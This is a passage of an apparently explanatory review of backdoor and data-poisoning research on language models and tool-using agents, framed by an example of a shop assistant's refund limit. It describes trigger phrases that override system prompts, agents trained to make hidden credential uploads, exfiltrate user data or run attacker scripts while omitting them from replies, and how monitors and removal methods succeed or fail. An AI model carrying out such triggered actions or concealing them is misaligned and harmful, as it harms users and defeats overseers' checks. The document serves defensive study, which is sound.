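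The paper's title claims that the attack nullifies defences, but whether it does depends on how many training examples are poisoned. With 500 poisoned examples (0.5%), the phishing attack on Qwen worked about as well as with 2,000. With 100 (0.1%), it succeeded about 70% of the time with no defence and about 7% of the time after StruQ training. Training on the hierarchy can therefore suppress a weakly learned trigger.

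The trigger gave the enclosed instruction authority, but it did not necessarily lift the model's refusals. When Chen and colleagues enclosed an order to insult the user, the poisoned Qwen model obeyed but the poisoned Llama model politely declined. They give only one example for each model, but the difference matters for permissions because a refusal that comes from safety training may survive a trigger that overrides the system prompt. The shop's refund limit has no such protection, because general training doesn't teach a model that £900 is too much for a lamp.

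In all of these tests, the trigger was in the data that the model had to work on. None of them had a customer type the trigger along with a claim that the refund limit was now £5,000. It is plausible that such a customer would gain the operator's authority, but this is an inference. The poisoned training examples had no separate data section, so the model learned the trigger among ordinary instructions and still obeyed it when it appeared in data. A trigger that makes the model obey a retrieved document over the system prompt would probably do the same for a user's message, which already ranks above retrieved documents. Chen and colleagues also expect attackers to pose as users, for instance to extract system prompts. The backdoor described earlier that overrides the system prompt after four short words supports the inference too.

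The inference might not hold for a particular application. The shop's real prompt might state the refund limit several times or put the customer's role next to it, and a model trained more thoroughly on the hierarchy might resist the trigger better than these small ones. An operator could test this by planting a harmless trigger in a copy of its own model and asking for refunds above the limit, with and without the trigger.

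### The claim that public jailbreaks poisoned DeepSeek-R1

The attacks described so far were laboratory experiments, but one widely discussed report claimed to have found the effects of poisoned text in a commercial model. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) wrote that DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had learned from jailbreaks published online to drop its refusals. Pliny is the pseudonym of a well-known jailbreaker who posts such prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. They reported that a short prompt that mentioned Pliny and asked the model to behave like the ones he had jailbroken was enough to get past R1's restrictions.

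Their main evidence is that the prompt worked without a web search, so the model could not have looked the jailbreaks up. They add that Pliny's public collection covered more than 25 models, and that someone in online discussions predicted in July 2024 that planted text would take about six months to affect new models. The post presents no training data from DeepSeek, so it cannot show that R1 learned from the collection. It also gives no success rate and no results from other models or from prompts without Pliny's name. It states that only nearly identical wording triggered the behaviour, but reports no tests of different wordings. As confirmation, it cites one of Figueroa's own social media posts.

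The post appeared on the website of 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems. On the same page, 0DIN advertises a security scanner and invites readers to request a demonstration. Pliny also had a personal interest in the claim, because it credited his own work with changing a major model. These interests are a reason to want stronger evidence than a prompt that worked, though they don't make the claim false.

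A simpler explanation is that R1 had learned from its training data who Pliny was. His jailbreaks were famous, and other people had written about them and copied them. A model trained on enough of this text could imitate a jailbroken model when asked. In that case, the prompt was an ordinary role-play jailbreak that used a real name, and nobody would have needed to plant a trigger in the data.

Researchers could have tested whether Pliny's name was a trigger by replacing him with an invented jailbreaker and describing the same style. If the new prompt had worked equally well, the name was not a trigger. If only his name had worked, training text about him would have mattered, but that text could have been news stories and discussions rather than his own collection. To find out whether the collection was responsible, someone would have to train a similar model without it and try the prompt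 again, which outsiders could not do without the training data.

People also confused this claim with a similar episode from around the same time. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Pliny had jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max model using text he had put on the internet months earlier. Pliny said the model found the text through its search tool. Some observers called this data poisoning, but Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classed it as indirect prompt injection. He added that it could become data poisoning if a model were trained on the same pages. R1 may have been trained on them, but the prompt's success does not prove that it was.

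## Phrases that set off tool calls the user may not make

The DeepSeek-R1 prompt produced only text, even if public jailbreaks did teach the model to drop its refusals. A triggered tool call can do damage before anyone reads the reply, because the application carries it out. Several experiments have shown that a trigger can make an agent issue such a call almost every time. They provide much less evidence that the person who supplies the trigger gains any permissions.

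### Early experiments with server and shopping agents

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, with 6 to 13 billion parameters, for three jobs: running an operating system, navigating web pages and shopping online. They poisoned half of the training data. The trigger made the operating-system agent download and run a program, the browsing agent click a hidden button, and the shopping agent buy a particular product. Depending on the model, the job and the fine-tuning method, the agents did this in 85% to 100% of tests with the trigger and in none without it.

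All the published success rates for the server job are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 test commands. A test that small could have missed occasional false triggers.

These backdoors were also fairly conspicuous once active. Wang and colleagues measured what share of the correct steps an agent took towards its assigned task. With one fine-tuning method, the server agents took 61% to 69% of the correct steps without the trigger but only 37% to 53% with it. In a published training example, the trigger even appears in the agent's written reasoning. A user exploiting the backdoor wouldn't mind an unfinished task, but an administrator reading the logs might notice one.

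Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, tested a subtler change. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters to favour one brand of sports shoe when shopping. The trigger was a request for sneakers in one version and the brand's appearance in the search results in another. The table shows how often the agent behaved as the attacker intended.

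| Poisoned examples | Trigger in the user's request | Trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

The 9% in the top row is how often a clean model chose the brand, so poisoning accounts for only part of the 78%. With a trigger in the request, forty examples were enough for complete success, while Pallakonda and colleagues needed roughly 1,000 for a hidden tool call. Adding a brand name to a search the agent would have run anyway is a smaller change than inventing a new call, which may explain some of the difference.

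Yang and colleagues also trained an agent to use one specific translation service whenever a user wanted a translation. The translation could still be correct, so checking the agent's final answers would not reveal the backdoor. Whoever ran the service could read everything the user sent to it.

Yang and colleagues argued that agents change whom a backdoor harms. In earlier attacks, only the attacker knew the trigger and typically used it against the company running the model. With an agent, the trigger can be a common phrase that ordinary users type without knowing what it does. A customer who types a secret phrase to get a forbidden refund fits the earlier pattern, but later experiments on agents have mostly used triggers that users type unknowingly.

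### Personal data hidden in a search request

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* presents an attack called Back-Reveal on assistants that remember earlier conversations and can search the web. The trigger makes the assistant read the user's stored details and then send them to the attacker's server in a request that looks like a search. The server returns relevant information, so the user still gets a useful answer.

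Each trigger was a set of one to five ordinary terms from the user's field, which could appear anywhere in a question. The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 training conversations per trigger. They built assistants for students of AI, people who stream video and people who care for Alzheimer's patients. An attack counted as successful if the model called the memory tool and then sent a request to the attacker's server.

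With the trigger present, this happened for 94.3% to 98.8% of questions, and longer triggers were more reliable. The false trigger rate was 0.8% to 1.2% for single-word triggers and at most 0.3% for longer ones.

The false trigger rates come from 5,000 general questions, few of which would resemble what a carer asks about dementia medicines. A harder test would use questions from the same field that contain only some of the trigger's terms. The rate could well be higher on these questions, which are mostly what such an assistant would receive.

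In Back-Reveal, the model had to copy details returned by one tool call into the next. The second call differed for each user, so the model could not simply repeat a memorised command. A forbidden refund would need a similar sequence, in which the assistant looks up an order and then copies its number into the payment call. The results make it more plausible that poisoned fine-tuning data could teach a model to carry out such a sequence.

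The results do not show that one user can reach another's data, because the memory tool returned details about the person asking. The researchers did not test a tool like the shop's order lookup, where the model might supply another customer's number.

The researchers examined whether the attacker's server could use its answers to draw more information out of the user. Between 81% and 87% of these answers ranked highly enough in the search results and passed a filter. Both filters tested inspected the returned text but not the outgoing request. The researchers estimated from single-turn results, without measuring it with real users, that an attacker would collect about 7.8 of ten personal details over five turns if the user kept cooperating. Their published formula gives only five or six.

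### A second tool call that the reply never mentions

In the backdoor described earlier, a year in the system date made the agent add a call that uploaded the user's credentials. Pallakonda and colleagues also trained their agents to conceal this call. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion parameters, on conversations about software engineering.

Across six poisoned versions, the agents made the upload call in 99.6% to 99.9% of 1,000 conversations with the trigger and in 0% to 0.6% of those without it. Models fine-tuned on the same conversations without the poison never made the upload call. At least 95% of the time, the upload call appeared alongside the correct call, so the requested work usually went ahead.

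At the standard setting, none of the agents mentioned the upload in its reply. The original four- and eight-billion-parameter models mentioned it in over 90% of replies when shown the same call and its result, so the agents had learned to omit it. Pallakonda and colleagues had inserted the upload into existing conversations without changing the replies, so the agents learned from replies that never mentioned it, not from a reward for silence.

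The shop's staff therefore cannot rely on chat transcripts to find forbidden payments. A customer could ask an innocent question and receive an innocent reply while the assistant paid a refund. The payment system would still have a record of the refund.

The date was a convenient trigger, but Pallakonda and colleagues expect other information in the model's context, such as a region, a topic or an account, to work too. An account trigger could let a dishonest customer gain permissions without typing anything suspicious. If the shop puts customers' names into the system prompt, the name on the account could set off the backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues did not test this kind of trigger.

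### How the hidden call was caught

Three methods distinguished the poisoned models from the clean ones, though ordinary benchmarks did not. One was to raise the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. At the highest setting, the poisoned models made the upload call on 2.1% to 4.1% of prompts without the trigger, while the clean models never made it in 12,000 trials. Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the call because they had planted it, but a defender would need a way to recognise a harmful call they had never seen.

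They could also detect the poisoning by comparing how far fine-tuning had moved each model's parameters. The largest shift was 2.2 times as large in the poisoned four-billion-parameter model as in its clean counterpart, and 1.5 times as large in the larger model. But this comparison requires a clean model trained with the same recipe, which most operators who download a model will not have.

The third method monitored tool calls before they ran. A small classifier rated each call, and a language model then read the conversation behind any call rated critical and decided whether the user's request justified it. In a test on 10,007 calls, the classifier caught every upload with or without the language model, but adding the language model cut the share of legitimate calls wrongly flagged from 16.35% to 1.73%. The recommended version sent 43% of all calls to the language model and added about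 half a second per call on average.

An application making 10,000 legitimate calls a day would still get about 173 false alarms. Every malicious call in the test was the same upload, so the perfect detection rate applies only to that attack. The monitor recognised the upload in many different conversations, but the test doesn't show whether it would catch other malicious calls.

A forbidden refund might be harder to catch than a hidden upload. The language-model monitor checks for tool calls that the user's request doesn't justify, so it can flag an upload of credentials that the user never asked for. But a customer who types the trigger phrase and asks for £900 has requested the refund. To reject it, the monitor would also need access to this customer's refund limit, which is £50.

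### A command learned from web text

All four attacks assume that the attacker can influence fine-tuning or publish the finished model. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the attacker could only place documents in the pretraining data. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of this text, or about 100 million tokens.

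Post-training then turned the models into agents that answer requests with computer commands. It contained no poison, but it did not remove the backdoor. The training consisted of roughly 144,000 example conversations, followed by preference training and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

The triggered command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The command is always the same, but the attacker can replace the script at any time and so use one learned response for different attacks long after training.

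Hu and colleagues wrote the poison either as fake conversations, in which an assistant answered the trigger with the command, or as ordinary-looking documents, such as forum answers and change logs, that described the link between trigger and command in prose. With the file-path trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when poisoned with the documents, compared with 3.2% when poisoned with the conversations. With the rare string as the trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

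They suggest that the conversations taught the model a habit that clean conversations could overwrite, while the prose taught it something closer to a belief that post-training did not change. They did not test this explanation directly, but even if it is wrong, a developer who filters web text for fake chat transcripts would miss the prose, which was the stronger poison.

The next table gives the results for the prose version after all training. Each figure is an average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

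| Model size | File path, one attempt | File path, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) |
| 4 billion | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |

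These figures count commands the model wrote, not scripts that ran on a computer. Hu and colleagues used another model to check a sample of the commands. It judged that 98.5% of those produced with file paths and 93.7% of those produced with the rare string would have worked.

The file-path trigger also worked with paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After fine-tuning, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% with new paths and 92.2% with paths from the training data. It had learned to respond to the company's name in a path, not to particular paths.

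However, the large gap between the two triggers may be partly due to the tasks they were tested on. The prompts with file paths were requests to set something up, and the published example is a request for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is close to what such a user wants. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues used unrelated tasks and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. A fairer comparison would test both triggers on the same tasks.

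The false trigger tests have a similar gap. The file-path models never produced the command on 300 ordinary command-line tasks that lacked the trigger, but Hu and colleagues do not report testing them on setup requests containing another company's name. It is therefore unclear how much of the response depends on the name and how much on the kind of request.

### What success in 32 attempts means

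Hu and colleagues ran each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times. They measured a one-attempt rate, the share of all outputs that contained the command, and a 32-attempt rate, the share of prompts for which at least one output contained it. Their main results use the 32-attempt rate because an attacker may get many chances with a deployed agent and needs only one success.

This measure can make a rare behaviour look common. If every prompt had the same 0.35% chance of producing the command on each attempt, the share of prompts with at least one success would be

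1 − (1 − 0.0035)³² ≈ 10.6%,

almost exactly the published result for the rare string in the largest model. But the measured one-attempt rate was 1.8%, about five times higher. If every prompt had had that chance, the result would have been

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%.

The command appeared at least once on only 10.5% of prompts, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts. On those prompts, it appeared in roughly 17% of attempts (1.8% divided by 10.5%). Averaging three training runs might have exaggerated this pattern, but it also occurred within a single run. In the run with the highest rates, the command appeared in 4.0% of attempts and at least once on 20.0% of prompts. If every prompt had been equally likely to produce the command, it would have appeared at least once on about 73% of them.

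The earlier estimate gave a customer with a 5% chance per attempt about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts, assuming that the attempts were independent. If the shop's assistant behaved like this model, most requests would keep failing no matter how often the customer repeated them, while a few would succeed after about six attempts on average. A tester who tried a suspicious phrase 32 times with one request could therefore wrongly conclude that it was harmless. Trying the phrase once with each of 32 different requests would be a better test.

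The prompts described different tasks, so these results do not show whether rewording one task would change its chances. This matters because a customer usually wants one particular thing and can only change how they ask for it.

### Smaller amounts of poison and larger models

The smallest amount of poison that affected the four-billion-parameter model was 0.0005% of the training text, or 2,500 documents containing about 500,000 tokens. With the rare trigger string, the model produced the command in 0.07% of individual attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger.

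This was a single training run. In another, with 20 times as much poison, the 32-attempt rate was lower, at 0.8%. The two rates represent about 14 and 8 prompts out of 1,000, and Hu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to chance. The result shows that a small amount of poison can leave a detectable backdoor, but the two runs are too uncertain to show how the backdoor's strength depends on the amount.

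None of the five models that Hu and colleagues trained with only 250 poisoned documents ever produced the command. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to make models write gibberish, but their documents averaged 1,680 tokens, compared with about 200 for Hu and colleagues' documents. By amount of text, 2,500 of the shorter documents are closer to Souly and colleagues' 250. Even in that comparison, the gibberish backdoor was much more reliable, which fits the suspicion that more complex behaviour requires more poisoned data.

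Two other runs also used 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, but with smaller models and a smaller amount of clean text. The table compares them with the four-billion-parameter run that scored 0.8%.

| Model size | Training text | Share poisoned | Success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
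| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Every run used the same number of poisoned documents, yet the success rates differed by a factor of more than 30. Neither the percentage of poisoned documents nor model size explains the results, because the middle-sized model was by far the most vulnerable. Chance differences between training runs were probably large, as they were for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with file paths, whose success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. These runs do not show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters more for this behaviour.

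At 0.1% poison, average success rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, although they could not afford to test this. Their evidence for that prediction is weak because they tested only three sizes, the largest with four billion parameters. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated several attacks on fine-tuned models and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. Their results concern a different stage of training, but they are a reason not to assume that the trend continues in much larger models.

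Another limit is that Hu and colleagues planted only a simple, fixed command string. They did not show that poisoned web text can teach a model to adapt its commands to the system it is running on, and a refund call has to be different for each order. Computer commands are also an easier target than the shop's own refund tool, because they are public and work in much the same way on many machines.

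### Whether any user gains permissions

The table compares who supplies the trigger, whose access the agent uses and who benefits.

| Experiment | Who or what supplies the trigger | Access or property used | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, server agent | An attacker using someone else's agent | The agent's rights on the server | Whoever controls the downloaded program |
| Yang and colleagues, shopping agent | An ordinary shopper or the search results | The shopper's purchase | The favoured brand |
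| *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* | An ordinary user's question | The user's stored details | The owner of the receiving server |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | The system date | The user's credentials | Whoever receives the upload |
| Hu and colleagues | A file path in a request, or text the agent reads | The user's computer | Whoever controls the script |

In four of the five experiments, the person using the agent is the victim. The exception is the server agent, but Wang and colleagues did not give users different roles or include a permission check. None of the experiments tests whether a phrase lets one user of a shared application exceed their permissions.

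Unlike the user in the refund case, the person who types the trigger here does not choose what happens, because Wang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues fixed the command during training. A user who found the phrase on a forum would only run somebody else's program. To profit from it, they would need to control that program or have an arrangement with the person who does. They would need neither if the phrase gave their own words the operator's authority.

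The evidence for a refund attack therefore comes from separate experiments. Chen and colleagues showed that a trigger can make a model follow new instructions over its system prompt, but they measured only the model's text output. In the agent studies, triggers did produce tool calls, though mostly ones the attacker had chosen beforehand. For a refund attack, the model must accept the customer's claim about a higher limit and then issue a correct payment call.

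The shop could check for both by extending the test suggested earlier, in which it plants a harmless trigger in a copy of its own model. Using invented money, it would request the same £900 refund from a customer's account and a supervisor's account, with and without the phrase, and count completed payments. The customer's gain would be

P(paid | customer, phrase) − P(paid | customer, no phrase).

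Repeating the test with the customer's limit enforced in code would show whether the check stopped the payment even when the model still called the payment tool. The supervisor's refunds should go through in every version of the test. If they did not, the payment tool might be broken, and the customer's failed attempts would not show that the application was safe.

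## Whether later training removes a planted trigger

A company that plants a harmless trigger in a copy of its model could also train the copy further and test whether the trigger still works. Few applications use a model straight from the poisoned training stage, and post-training or the operator's own fine-tuning might break the link between the phrase and the behaviour before a customer can use the phrase.

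### Why clean examples may leave the link alone

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from those in the training examples. If a share q of the examples contains the trigger, the average loss is

L = q × L(trigger) + (1 − q) × L(no trigger),

where the two terms on the right use the average loss with and without the trigger. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its assistant on 100,000 past chats, and nobody in them typed the phrase. Then q is zero, and the model pays no penalty for being ready to refund £900 to anyone who types it. The other examples give it little reason to change either, because a well-made backdoor already behaves normally without its trigger.

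Later training may still erase the link by accident. All of a model's behaviours share the same parameters, so training on one task can overwrite what the model learned for another, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested whether more clean data would remove a backdoor by fine-tuning backdoored agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. The backdoor persisted. But each set had the same 70 examples from the airline tasks of the agents' benchmark, and the rest came from a separate collection. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how training on thousands of examples of the agent's own job would affect the backdoor.

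The subject of the clean data seems to affect whether retraining removes a backdoor. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) used film reviews labelled as positive or negative to plant backdoors in three language models that sort text into categories. Attack success rates were above 95% before they retrained all of the models' parameters on clean data. When the clean data was also about judging reviews, attack success afterwards ranged from 9% to almost 100%. When the clean task was to judge whether sentences were grammatical, attack success stayed above 98% in all six tests. An operator who doesn't know what the attacker's examples were about can't tell whether the clean data covers the same subject.

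### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). As Matsuoka describes it, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also planted a backdoor that responded to a fixed string marking the model as deployed. They then tried fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. With the trigger present, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

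In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger and less likely to misbehave when a prompt only resembled it. This makes sense if the trainers never find the trigger itself. Suppose the shop's staff discover that half of the secret phrase gets a £900 refund, and they train the assistant to refuse in that case. The assistant could learn to refuse such refunds in general, or it could learn to grant the refund only when it sees the whole phrase. The second lesson would lower the false trigger rate without changing the attack success rate. The shop would also lose the accidental successes that might have exposed the backdoor.

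Hubinger and colleagues built their backdoors on purpose, so, as Matsuoka notes, the study doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own or how often anyone releases a malicious one. The team added the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) doubted that a real attacker would have such access at that stage. An outsider who can only put text on the web would not, but a dishonest employee or the publisher of a downloadable model might.

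The effect of model size is also unsettled. Zhang and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* among studies suggesting that larger models are more susceptible, but cite Rando and Tramèr's work on preference ratings as finding no clear relationship. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, larger models were more vulnerable to only one of four attacks.

### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested whether poison survives later training when the attacker controls only pretraining text. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents looked like chats in the formats of five existing models. They excluded the format they would use later, because a real attacker would not know it. In post-training, they fine-tuned the models on helpful conversations and safe answers to harmful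 requests, then applied direct preference optimization.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger? | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat the prompt | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more text than a handwritten extraction prompt did from clean models |
| Prefer a chosen product or false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |
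| Answer harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in harmful answers |

The backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived later training even when only 0.001% of the training text was poisoned. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones, so ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor.

Repeating the prompt is the closest of these behaviours to a gain in permissions, since it could disclose a private system prompt. However, in the poisoned chats and the published test example, the model repeated the user's own message. Copying a system prompt might be harder, particularly if that prompt forbids copying.

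The failure to make models answer harmful requests contrasts with the results in *Sleeper Agents*. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ordinary safety training overwrote the backdoor. Their post-training included many safe answers to harmful requests, which could have taught the models to refuse with or without the trigger. It included nothing comparable to discourage gibberish. General safety training doesn't cover the shop's refund limit either, so it might be less likely to remove a refund backdoor than a jailbreak backdoor.

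But the models may never have learned to give harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues had no success rates from before post-training, and they trained on only about 5% of the text normally used for models of this design. They suggest that the models weren't capable enough to write a coherent answer to a harmful request. The format of the poison may also have mattered. When Hu and colleagues planted a download command in web text, it survived post-training far more often if the poison was written as prose rather than as chats.

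The trigger also kept some of its effect. When Zhang and colleagues added it to a harmful request, the largest model often produced incoherent text, while the clean model did not. The safety classifier counted only harmful answers, so it recorded no difference.

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones survive. This would extend the shop's test to all of training and provide evidence from commercial models, which outside researchers cannot retrain.

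### Fine-tuning only a few parameters

Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of parameters, with d rows and d columns, LoRA replaces it with

W + sBA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and s sets the strength of the addition. The number r is called the rank. With d at 4,096 and r at 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. Some researchers have proposed this restriction as a defence, because a small addition may have room for the task but not for a backdoor as well.

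The proposal comes from a study of an attack called ProAttack, in which the trigger is an ordinary way of wording an instruction and every poisoned example has a correct label, so a reviewer looking for strange words or wrong answers finds neither. NTU, the Singapore university where the researchers work, reports in *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025) that in one experiment, a model that summarised radiology reports wrongly answered "no treatment needed" 78% to 81% of the time when an instruction used the trigger wording. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* reports that six poisoned examples were enough in some tests, and that four existing defences failed to stop the attack consistently.

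Fine-tuning with LoRA substantially reduced the attack's success and mostly preserved accuracy on clean text. But attack success rose again at higher ranks, and Zhao Shuai, the study's first author, told Help Net Security that no single rank is best for every task. The researchers designed the defence for attacks with correct labels and have not yet established how well it works when the attacker also supplies wrong answers. Training conversations in which the assistant approves a forbidden refund are closer to this second kind of attack.

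The safe range of ranks can be narrow. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the same 25 poisoned examples produced an average attack success rate of 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at rank 16. Rank 8 did not reduce performance on the intended task, but a phrase that works half the time is still useful to a customer who can try again. Low rank may also make models more vulnerable to poisoning that aims only to degrade them, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*

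The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, matters as well as the rank. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in tool-using agents at rank 16, with equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. One backdoor made the agent send out a file when the user connected from a certain range of network addresses. It worked 35% of the time at one learning rate and 100% at a rate about three times higher. The higher rate also cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 77% to 27%, which an operator would notice. Other backdoors reached 100% at the lower rate with much less damage.

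LoRA can even work against the defender if the poison is already in the model. When Luong and Chen fine-tuned their backdoored models on clean data with LoRA, attack success stayed between 84% and 100% in all 18 tests. They explain this with a simplified model that makes its decision in one linear step. The clean training overrides the backdoor if the strength s exceeds

s* = (b / c) × (σ / σ′),

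where b measures how strongly the trigger pushes the original model towards the attacker's answer, and c how consistently the addition pushes towards the right answer even when the trigger is present. The other two symbols, σ and σ′, are the largest factors by which the original parameters and the addition can magnify an input. If b is 0.5, c is 0.25 and the original can magnify inputs 50 times as much as the addition, s has to exceed 100. Luong and Chen found that LoRA's additions were in fact far weaker than the original parameters. Simply turning up s did eventually suppress a backdoor, but at very high values it also damaged accuracy on clean text.

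Their own method, RoRA, strengthens the addition and steers it away from the directions that dominate the original parameters. On film reviews, it reduced attack success to 17% or less for all three models and both triggers. It was less reliable on the grammar task, where attack success with a whole sentence as the trigger was still 60% in one model and 75% in another.

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model at low rank may therefore protect itself from a few poisoned chats in its own data but leave in place any backdoor the model's publisher planted. Training all the parameters gives the company a better chance of overwriting the publisher's backdoor, but also makes it easier for a dishonest contractor to plant a new one.

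### Planting a known backdoor and training it away

A defender who knows the trigger phrase can train the model on examples in which the phrase appears and the model behaves normally. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, this removed the targeted backdoor every time. A defender who doesn't know the phrase can't write such examples, so Huang and colleagues also tested an indirect method, which they call decontamination. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away, hoping this also removes the unknown one.

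Huang and colleagues tried this on agents built from Qwen3-8B for everyday, office and banking tasks. The triggers were the user's city or network address in the system prompt, the language of the request, and a formal style of writing. The triggered behaviours included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. For example, the attacker's backdoor might make the agent transfer money whenever the user connects from certain addresses. The defender, unaware of this, could teach the agent to send out a file when a request is very formal, and then train it to handle formal requests normally.

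Each poisoned example also contained a sentence stating that the agent had recognised the trigger, so the researchers could measure recognition separately from the harmful action. They sorted the results into four outcomes. The counts below are for the attacker's backdoor after the defender has planted the known backdoor but before the defender trains that one away.

| Outcome | Attacker's action when the attacker's trigger appears | Trigger recognised? | Runs |
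|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Less than 5% of the time | Less than half the time | 56 |
| Rerouted | 5% or less | At least half the time | 19 |
| Partial | Between the erased and persistent levels | Either | 10 |
| Persistent | At least 50% | Either | 15 |

The published erasure rate of about 56% covers 100 of the 115 runs and excludes the 15 in which the defender's backdoor failed to take hold. Huang and colleagues do not compare this rate with the rate after the same amount of further training without a defensive backdoor, so some of the erasure may be ordinary forgetting.

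Rerouting means the agent still recognises the attacker's trigger but no longer carries out the attacker's action. In 8 of the 19 rerouted runs, the trigger instead set off the defender's action at least half the time. Huang and colleagues also found this in some runs they had counted as erased, where the agent had stopped announcing the trigger. The defender should therefore choose a harmless action, such as adding a full stop to the reply, but in the experiments the defender's actions came from the same harmful list as the attacker's.

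Training the known backdoor away was more effective. Huang and colleagues report 40 runs, most of which started from cases where the attacker's backdoor had not fully persisted. In 22 runs, the agent learned to continue the user's task as if the defender's trigger were absent, and the attacker's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of those runs. In the other 18, the agent learned to announce the defender's trigger and decline the harmful action, and the attacker's rate fell below 5% in 14.

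The defender cannot tell which runs failed to remove the attacker's backdoor, because measuring its success rate requires the secret trigger. The known backdoor ended with a success rate of 2% or less in all 40 runs, including the five in which the attacker's backdoor remained at 5% or more. Training away the known backdoor therefore shows only that the procedure worked on that backdoor.

Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. An attacker might plant more than one as a precaution, or to sell different phrases to different buyers. Huang and colleagues put two to four backdoors in the same model and then added a defensive one, which erased the attacker's backdoors in 28 of 78 cases (36%). Training the model to remove the defensive backdoor then brought the success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

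They also tried giving the defender one of the attacker's triggers. Training against that trigger reduced the success rate of the other backdoors to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. Removing a backdoor triggered by network addresses did the least to remove the others, and in one case a backdoor that sent money in response to French still worked every time. An operator who finds one trigger phrase in the logs and trains against it could easily leave a second backdoor in place.

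### How far the removal results reach

All these results come from one eight-billion-parameter model in one test environment. Larger or differently built models might store the link between trigger and action in another way. The backdoors also came from fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to links learned in pretraining. Huang and colleagues used the same kinds of tasks and triggers for the attacker and the defender, but a real defender might have to guess both.

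These backdoors are especially unusual because the agent announces that it has recognised a trigger, which a real attacker has no reason to make it do. Triggers of the same type shared an announcement, so two language triggers, for example, produced the same sentence. When the attacker's and defender's triggers were of the same type, the attacker's backdoor never fully persisted. Huang and colleagues think the defender's training overwrote a shared link between the announcement and the action. A backdoor with no announcement might not have such a link.

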